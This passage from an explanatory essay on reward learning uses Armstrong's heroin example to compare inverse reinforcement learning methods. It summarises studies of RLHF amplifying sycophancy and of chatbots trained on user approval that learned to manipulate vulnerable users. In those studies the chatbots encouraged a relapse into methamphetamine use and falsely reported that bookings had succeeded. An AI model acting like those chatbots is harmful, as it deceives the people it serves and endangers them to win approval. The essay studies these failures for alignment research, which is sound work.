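The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the person's behaviour depends on the reward parameters. Halving the average model error halves the limit on the error in the reward.

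The result requires the probability of a person's behaviour to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but they expect many ordinary biases to satisfy it.

They tested the idea on simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping off course, cared too much about the near future or were still learning the task. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In every test, a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward, with no sudden failures.

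The experiments are more informative than some of the formal limits. For someone who is too short-sighted, the limit on the error in the human model is

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors ÷ ((1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ is the discount factor the AI assumes and γ₂ is the person's own. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this comes to 800. A model that predicted all five actions with equal probability would have an error of at most 1.6, so a limit of 800 rules out nothing.

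The reassuring theorem doesn't cover the heroin case. It assumes the data single out one reward function, which Hong and colleagues call a rather strong assumption. It also requires behaviour in every situation to depend on every reward parameter. The compound reward violates this condition, because someone left alone behaves the same way however much they would value heroin after an injection.

Even a small error in the inferred reward might also do a lot of harm, because some environments would magnify it. For this reason, Hong and colleagues bound the distance between the inferred and true rewards, but not the loss from acting on the inferred one. They warn that anyone who relies on their result when its conditions don't hold could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

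### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in an AI's model of human behaviour are harmless. They assume the AI has unlimited data about how a person behaves. An error counts as harmless if the AI still infers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly.

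| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the best actions are always the most probable and no action has zero probability | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much more robust to human mistakes than the assumption of perfect optimality. It can handle very strange patterns of mistakes, provided that the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. For example, if refusing heroin is best, the model can handle a person's addiction only if they refuse it more often than they take it.

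None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. In a hypothetical example of the first error, a person can have 1 unit now or a benefit, such as better health, that will be worth 2.5 units in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the benefit is worth only 0.87 today, so they take the 1 unit. An AI that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the benefit will be worth less than about 1.1 when it arrives. If the AI could then halve the wait, the benefit would be worth 1.48 to the person today, but the AI would value it at no more than 1.05.

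Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They note that their standard is strict, since it requires the optimal policies to be exactly right, and that a nearly correct discount factor should give nearly correct policies. But in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors in the inferred reward and concluded that very mild misspecification can make them very large.

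Skalse and Abate's conclusion is far more pessimistic than that of Hong and colleagues, but the two don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume there is no ambiguity between reward functions and study biases that behave regularly, while Skalse and Abate want guarantees that hold without those assumptions. Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a robot learning where to land a spacecraft. Skalse and Abate's is more relevant to an AI deciding whether to force a drug on someone, because the AI has to compare outcomes that the person has never chosen between.

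Designers can at least avoid making the AI too confident. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If someone chooses an option that is 2 units worse than the only alternative, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of 0.12 under the person's true reward when β = 1, but only about 0.00005 when β = 5. With the higher β, a single mistake can lead the AI to almost rule out the true reward.

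They estimated β by asking people to pursue a reward that the AI already knew, and then used the estimate to infer unknown rewards. In simulations, this helped even when the person had a systematic bias that the Boltzmann model leaves out. They also found that when people perform a task very badly, the AI learns more from asking them to compare two options than from watching them do the task.

A lower β has mixed effects on the off switch. The AI stays uncertain for longer, which gives it more reason to ask, but it also trusts the answer less. An estimate of β from a harmless task may also be far too high for someone with a strong craving.

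### When acting naturally reveals too little

An AI can also remain unsure about the reward and still leave the person unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, shows this with a game about building blocks.

A person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more, the person first. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The robot uses standard inverse reinforcement learning, so it assumes the person acts as if building alone.

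Someone who wants the first shape will put their block at the side. Someone who wants the second is equally happy to put it at the side or on top, so they choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the first shape, then after a block at the side it becomes

b ÷ (b + 0.5 × (1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

This is the most the robot can infer, even if it believes that the person is perfectly rational. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and completed the same shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the first shape can do nothing to get it.

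The robot still gives the first shape a probability of 0.33, so it isn't falsely certain like the heroin agent. Its doubt doesn't protect the person because the game gives them no chance to object. If the robot could propose its move and wait, a rational person would stop it from putting the block on top. Waiting would then be worth 2 to the robot, compared with 1.33 for going ahead.

The paper proposes changing the human model. The robot assumes that the person has thought about how a standard robot, with some random error, would respond to each move. A person who wants the second shape should put their block on top, because the robot will probably put the next one at the side. A block at the side might make the robot think they want the first shape. The robot can therefore treat a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. As the person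 approaches perfect rationality, each signal becomes conclusive, whatever the robot initially believed.

The signals are weaker when the person is less rational. If b is 0.2 and the robot's own β in this reasoning is 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the first shape to 0.31 when the person's β is 1 and to 0.71 when it is 5. The robot builds the right shape only in the second case.

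The remedy can also lead to more errors if the person doesn't know the convention. Suppose again that b is 0.2 and correctly reflects how often people want the first shape. If people act as though they were alone, the standard robot builds the wrong shape whenever the person wants the first one, which is 20 per cent of the time. The new robot gets those cases right, but it builds the wrong shape for half the people who want the second, so it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. With the new robot, though, anyone who learns the signals can get the shape they want.

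The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. It tests the method by calculation on the block game, not with people. The robot also needs a list of goals that includes the true one, which is the requirement Carey criticised.

This method is poorly suited to interpreting an addict's craving, because it assumes that people choose their actions partly for what the AI will infer from them. Someone who seeks another dose after a forced injection isn't trying to tell the AI anything. A refusal before the injection is much closer to a deliberate signal, and it takes almost no effort to give. An AI that treated the refusal as a deliberate signal would leave the person alone, provided that it considered it possible that they were better off without the drug.

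## How non-Bayesian methods compare

Many methods for learning what people want never average over a posterior. Some return a single reward function, others plan for the worst case, and the training behind many chatbots rewards responses that people approve of. Armstrong's heroin example is simple enough to work through by hand for several of these methods. The calculations below apply standard rules to his figures, and nobody in the dispute did them.

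### One best-fitting reward

A maximum-likelihood method picks the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most probable. *Heroin model* assumes that people are perfectly rational. Under that assumption, their behaviour after a forced injection and when left alone fits only the compound reward (2, −1). A maximum-likelihood AI therefore picks that reward and forces heroin on the person, as the Bayesian agent did.

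The prior made no difference there because the evidence left only one candidate. If the AI instead knows only how people behave when left alone, five reward functions fit equally well, all with −1 as their second part. An AI that uses likelihood alone forces heroin if it happens to pick (2, −1), is indifferent if it picks (1, −1), and abstains if it picks any of the other three. The Bayesian agent gives most of its probability to "mildly averse" and abstains.

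The same five reward functions tie under the corrected human model, in which forced heroin overrides whatever the person wanted. Armstrong's correction was enough for a Bayesian agent with his prior, but it doesn't determine what a maximum-likelihood agent will do.

Random mistakes make the difference larger. In the earlier model, a person has an 80 per cent chance of giving the right response and a 5 per cent chance of giving each wrong one. If the AI has watched one person of each kind, the compound reward gives these observations a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and "mildly averse" gives them 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the evidence favours the compound reward by 16 to one. The Bayesian agent's earlier prior favoured "mildly averse" by about 100 to one, so it still abstains, while the maximum-likelihood agent forces heroin after seeing a single craving.

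| Method | Rational model, both facts | 80% model, one person of each kind | Corrected model, both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | Force | Abstain | Abstain |
| Most probable reward in the posterior | Force | Abstain | Abstain |
| Maximum likelihood | Force | Force | Depends on how it breaks the tie |

The method in the middle row uses the prior but then keeps only the most probable reward function and discards the uncertainty, which can be just as dangerous. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an injection is worth 2 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, while abstaining is worth 1. An AI that acts on the most probable reward injects the person, whereas one that averages over both possibilities values the injection at −2.8 and abstains. An AI with a single reward function also has no reason to ask before it acts, because it has no uncertainty about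 the reward that the person's answer could resolve.

Ignoring the prior can help when it favours the wrong reward. Milli and colleagues also found that their maximum-likelihood robot was more robust than the Bayesian one to a wrong estimate of how rational people are. But in the heroin case, the prior contains the information that most people don't want heroin, and a method without a prior has to get that information elsewhere.

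Maximum-entropy methods also return one reward. They assume that the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, and they find the reward that best explains the behaviour on that assumption. Suppose that people who have had a forced injection take another dose 95 per cent of the time when offered one. For a single choice like this, the method infers that a dose is worth

ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.9

more than going without. It could equally well return a reward of 2.9 for the dose and 0 for going without, or 0 for the dose and −2.9 for going without. On average, the heroin branch is worth 2.8 in the first case and −0.15 in the other. If abstaining is worth 1, the AI injects the person or leaves them alone depending on a convention. Taylor's objection about the level of the branch applies to Bayesian agents too, but they can at least represent the level as unknown.

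Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to give methods of this family better evidence. Earlier researchers had shown that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about the reward. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments. It tries each in turn until its estimate is reliable, then requests demonstrations where it expects to gain the most information. In their experiments, this method inferred equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

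For heroin, the most useful extra environment would be one where the person decides whether to have the first injection. Someone who refuses has compared the futures with and without it, and drug-seeking after a first injection can't provide that comparison. But Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. When this is false, their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal, which may be a long way for an addict.

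A max-margin method chooses the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. As before, (x, y) gives a person's attitudes to heroin with and without a forced injection. With Armstrong's five responses, only (2, −1) fits, so the method returns it and the AI forces heroin. The margin matters if the AI records only whether a person seeks or avoids heroin. Suppose that seeking is worth x after an injection and y without one, and that avoiding is worth −x and −y respectively. Four reward functions then make the observed responses strictly best. The margins are 2x after an injection and −2y without one, so the method chooses (2, −2), which has the widest total margin.

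The method has turned a mild aversion into a strong one because a stronger aversion separates the two responses more clearly. Forcing heroin and abstaining are now worth 2 each, so the AI is indifferent between them, and a small saving in effort could determine which it chooses.

### Preparing for the worst case

A more cautious agent might consider several possible reward functions and choose an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Taylor's unknown constant is a good test of this approach. Suppose forcing heroin on the person is worth 2 + c and abstaining is worth 1, where c can be anything from −C to C and C is greater than 1. Nothing the person does in either case reveals c.

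Three standard rules give these results:

| Rule | Forcing heroin | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, with positive and negative c equally likely | 2 | 1 | Force |
| Best worst case | 2 − C | 1 | Abstain |
| Smallest greatest regret | Regret of up to C − 1 | Regret of up to C + 1 | Force |

Regret is how much more the AI could have got by choosing the other action. If c is −C, an AI that forces heroin on someone gets 2 − C when it could have got 1, so its regret is C − 1. If c is C, an AI that abstains gets 1 when it could have got 2 + C, so its regret is C + 1.

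The regret rule favours forcing heroin on people because it gives a missed benefit the same weight as a harm of the same size. With C at 1,000, an injection could be worth as little as −998, but the largest possible regret is 999 for forcing and 1,001 for abstaining, so the original advantage of 1 decides the choice. The result changes if the designers think heroin could be much worse than it looks but not much better. If c runs from −A to B, the rule favours abstaining whenever A is greater than B + 2.

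The apparent safety of the best-worst-case rule depends on where the designers put the unknown constant. Behaviour leaves open only the difference between the branches, so the designers could equally assign 2 to forcing heroin and 1 − c to abstaining. The difference is still 1 + c, but the worst case is now 2 for forcing and 1 − C for abstaining, so the cautious AI forces heroin. The other two rules choose the same action in both versions because they depend only on the difference.

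The worst-case rule therefore protects the person only if the designers treat leaving them alone as the option whose value is known. This assumption is sensible for someone who isn't addicted, but it could stop the AI from offering an addicted person treatment whose worst case looks bad.

There are also rules between averaging and preparing for the very worst. An AI could average over only the worst 5 per cent of its posterior. In the earlier example with a 1 in 2,000 chance that an injection is worth −998 instead of 2, the ordinary average of 1.5 led the AI to inject the person. Within the worst 5 per cent, the disaster has a probability of 1 in 100, and the average is

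0.01 × (−998) + 0.99 × 2 = −8

so the more cautious AI abstains.

No such rule helps Armstrong's original agent, because a cautious rule can respond only to rewards that the agent still considers possible. Once the evidence has ruled out every reward but one, maximising the average, maximising the worst case and minimising regret all lead the agent to force heroin on the person.

### Reward models learned from comparisons

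Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines maximum likelihood with a simple human model. For a language model, the people (raters) usually see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard model of that choice. If r is the reward of a response, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

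This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. The reward model is a program that predicts r for any response, and training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, A gets a reward about 1 higher than B. As in the heroin example, the comparisons reveal only differences in reward, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions.

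Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(k × r)

where k is larger the harder the training pushes for reward.

Shapira and colleagues used this formula to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's stated false belief. Suppose a language model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time before training, and the reward model scores agreement 1 higher than correction. After training, the language model will agree 40 per cent of the time if k = 1 and 83 per cent of the time if k = 3. If the reward model instead scored correction 1 higher, the language model would agree 8 per cent of the time with k = 1.

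Real responses of each kind vary in reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(k × r) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When k is small, the kind with the higher average reward also has the higher average of exp(k × r). When k is large, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can affect the comparison more than all the other responses.

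They also traced the rewards back to the raters. What counts is how strongly raters prefer agreement, as well as how often. For example, suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing response, and in the tenth, 99 per cent prefer the correction. Raters choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall. But the average log-odds, which determine the average reward gap if the model of raters is right, are

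0.9 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −0.09

so the reward model slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

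They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others, which supports the proposed mechanism. The reward models discouraged sycophancy on most of these prompts, though the problem was still common. Even so, a language model trained with full RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the corresponding version without it.

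Given enough comparisons, a Bayesian learner with the same human model would arrive at the same reward differences. The error comes from the human model, under which a rater's preference for a flattering answer still counts as evidence that the answer is better.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 brings the rate of agreement back down to 20 per cent. They prove that the right penalty stops the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but leave it to others to measure how much of RLHF's benefit this preserves. Developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. This is feasible for quiz questions, but when someone says they want heroin, developers would have to judge whether the person really does.

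Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. They didn't test this, but it would apply to a company that trains on its users' ratings of responses to their own prompts.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The closest experimental counterpart to the heroin example is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose earlier training made it decline most harmful requests. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up from users and the worst-rated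 sixteenth as having a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process with the new version.

They used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouraging a habit the user wanted to indulge | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking tickets | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
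| Advice on trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

All the simulated users in these first experiments gave exploitable feedback. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate hearing a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mixed groups of users. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to give everyone else sensible advice.

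A calculation with invented ratings shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, and everyone else does the reverse. The chatbot can then expect a higher rating for encouragement from any user who is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, identifying such a user takes a clue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the others, which a user's profile can easily contain.

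In the main experiment, the profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues tested whether the result depended on such an obvious clue, this time with half the users vulnerable. When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. When the conversations opened identically, it had to work out from the conversation which users were vulnerable, and it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

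One simulated user, Pedro, is a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine. He has been clean for three days, is exhausted at work, and asks whether he should take a small amount to get through the week. In his profile, he depends too much on the chatbot's guidance. A chatbot trained with users of whom 10 per cent were vulnerable told him he needed the drug and would lose his job without it. When the researchers changed the profile to describe someone willing to examine what addiction had done to his family, the same chatbot urged him not to relapse and suggested exercise or meditation.

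The chatbot wrote out its reasoning before each of these answers, and it justified its advice to Pedro as a way to help him feel better and keep his job. Williams and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate. In a harsher test, the profile said that a panel of thousands of doctors was certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and only one response in 20 advised against taking it.

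The result resembles the two-model agent more than Armstrong's. Training accurately identifies which responses produce approval, and approval counts as success however the chatbot obtained it. A consistent Bayesian agent that knew some users approve of whatever they want to hear would learn nothing about Pedro's interests from his approval. The chatbot can learn to win his approval without any theory of what he wants, because training strengthens whatever earned high ratings.

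Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "tampering", because their chatbots mostly exploit faults in how users give ratings rather than making lasting changes to what users value. The advice experiment comes closest to changing people, since the chatbot got some users to take a risk they had been unsure about. None of this required long-term planning. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not significantly increase harm.

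The obvious remedies worked only in part. Adding conversations from standard safety datasets made little difference, even when they formed 75 per cent of the training data. Having a different language model remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking experiment, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the second model to detect. A developer relying on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem, because the tests showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users.

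The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. The experiments show what training will do if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues say that testing real people would be expensive and, in settings like these, might be unethical. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments yet.

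Reports on deployed chatbots describe milder versions of the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting whether a user will continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none to an early question that clarified what they wanted. Training on the predictions would therefore have favoured flattery and long answers. The developers now use the predictions only as additional scores when ranking possible responses.

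*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives a more positive assessment of its own signal, a "love" reaction that users can give to a response. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper still recommends combining the signal with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly measures positive tone. The high correlation shows that a model can predict approval very well, but accurate prediction doesn't show that people are better off, either here or in the case of Armstrong's agent, which predicted them perfectly.

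### Means mistaken for ends

Reward learning from comparisons can go badly wrong even if the person is completely rational. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, if she likes sweet food, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that assumed she enjoys vegetables would cook more of them.

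The standard method assumes that people compare two short pieces of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each, but people also consider what is likely to come next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if someone compares single steps with the future in mind, and the data are unlimited and link all the situations, the method recovers the value of each situation instead of the person's reward function. That value includes all the future rewards the person expects from the situation.

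They use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The common state is worth 0, and a person trying to leave it usually waits a long time. It leads to an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, from which the person can move to a goal worth M. After reaching the goal, the person returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and the wait in the common state averages 98 steps. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, so the best policy earns 0.99 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the values of the other two are

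- 97.0 for the intermediate state, because the goal is only one step away;
- 99.0 for the goal.

The standard method wrongly treats these values as rewards. An AI that maximises them will enter the intermediate state and stay there, because the inferred reward for staying is 97 per step, while a full cycle would average only about 2. The person actually gets −1 per step for ever, the worst result possible in this environment.

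A much smaller mistake can have the same effect. If the AI had every reward right except that it assigned the intermediate state a reward of 5, it would still estimate 5 per step from staying there and only 1.05 from completing the cycle. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, causes this failure once M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

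Addiction treatment could be a similar case. Someone may choose to go through withdrawal because they want to be sober, and an AI that mistook the means for the end would value withdrawal itself. Whether it would try to prolong withdrawal depends on what else it could do.

The example is deliberately extreme. It requires a valuable goal that the person can reach only occasionally and an unpleasant step towards it where the AI can remain indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but their theorems about severe harm cover only this environment. With longer comparisons, the learned reward would mix reward and value instead of reflecting value alone. A model of the person that included their expectations about the future would address the cause directly, and a Bayesian learner would need such a model just as much.

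### Assistants that observe the reward

All these systems have to infer how good an outcome was from what people do or say. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sees the reward itself. In each of many rounds, the human knows their current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. Both then receive the same reward and see how large it was, but the assistant doesn't find out what any other response would have earned.

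This would have stopped the house-building AI much earlier, because that AI never learned that a house with hidden flaws was worth −100 to its owner. An assistant that saw the −100 would know it had made a mistake, whatever its model of the human implied. In the heroin case, an assistant that saw how bad an injection was wouldn't need to interpret the craving.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, here meaning how far the pair's total reward falls below 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or about the square root of T if the human and the assistant begin with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to strategies for the assistant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold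 without the code, or fourfold with it.

They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than 63 per cent in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The difficulty is computational, because the number of possible pairs of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. The limit would apply even if a single planner chose both strategies.

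A guarantee about total reward doesn't rule out serious harm along the way. The assistant learns how bad an action is by trying it. If leaving someone alone is worth 1 per round and an injection is worth 0, a guarantee of 63 per cent of the best total would still allow injections in 37 per cent of rounds. In a choice this simple, a good learning algorithm would soon stop injecting the person, but it might give at least one dose before it did.

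The guarantees also require that the person's preferences in every round be fixed before the game begins. They may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn without this condition. A forced injection that creates a craving violates the condition if the craving counts as a new preference.

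Someone also has to measure the reward. That may be possible for a parcel-sorting robot, because each parcel is either sorted correctly or not. If the reward is the user's rating, the assistant has the same problem as the therapy chatbot, and a user like Pedro may rate the worst advice highest.

### Which part to repair

The harm in these examples can come from the human model, the update rule or the decision rule. One can tell them apart by replacing a single part and checking whether the AI still does harm:

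| System | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's heroin agent | A human model in which heroin overrides people's wishes | Abstains, given his prior |
| Reward model trained on raters who prefer agreement | A human model that allows for this bias | No longer rewards agreement for its own sake |
| Maximum likelihood after one craving | An update rule that uses the prior | Abstains |
| Two-model agent | An update rule that interprets people with the model that predicts them | Abstains |
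| Agent that averages over the unknown level of the heroin branch | A decision rule that prepares for the worst case | Abstains, if the value of leaving people alone counts as known |

Replacing a part of the method that didn't cause the failure achieves little. Armstrong's agent already updates correctly, and a more cautious decision rule would choose the same action because only one reward is left. The agent in the bottom row may accurately model how people act within each branch and still inject someone, because averaging doesn't account for how bad the injection might be.

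The therapy chatbot is harder to diagnose because it has no separate parts to replace. A single training process determines both what it responds to in users and how it responds. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an argument for keeping the two apart. He compares training a program to learn accurate probabilities, to which people then apply their own costs, with building those costs into the training. Building in the costs can lead a program to ignore distinctions that someone will need later. He proves that when building them in makes additional information less valuable to the learner, and some further conditions hold, learning the probabilities first is at least as good for every decision based on expected utility. Building in the costs can be better if people find the probabilities too difficult to use.

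Suppose injecting someone who doesn't want heroin is 99 times as bad as failing to inject someone who does. Under Gans's formula, the AI should inject only if it is at least 99 per cent sure that the person wants it. If designers later decide that an unwanted injection is ten times worse than that, they can raise the threshold to about 99.9 per cent without retraining anything. But Armstrong's agent is certain of the compound reward, so it would pass either threshold.
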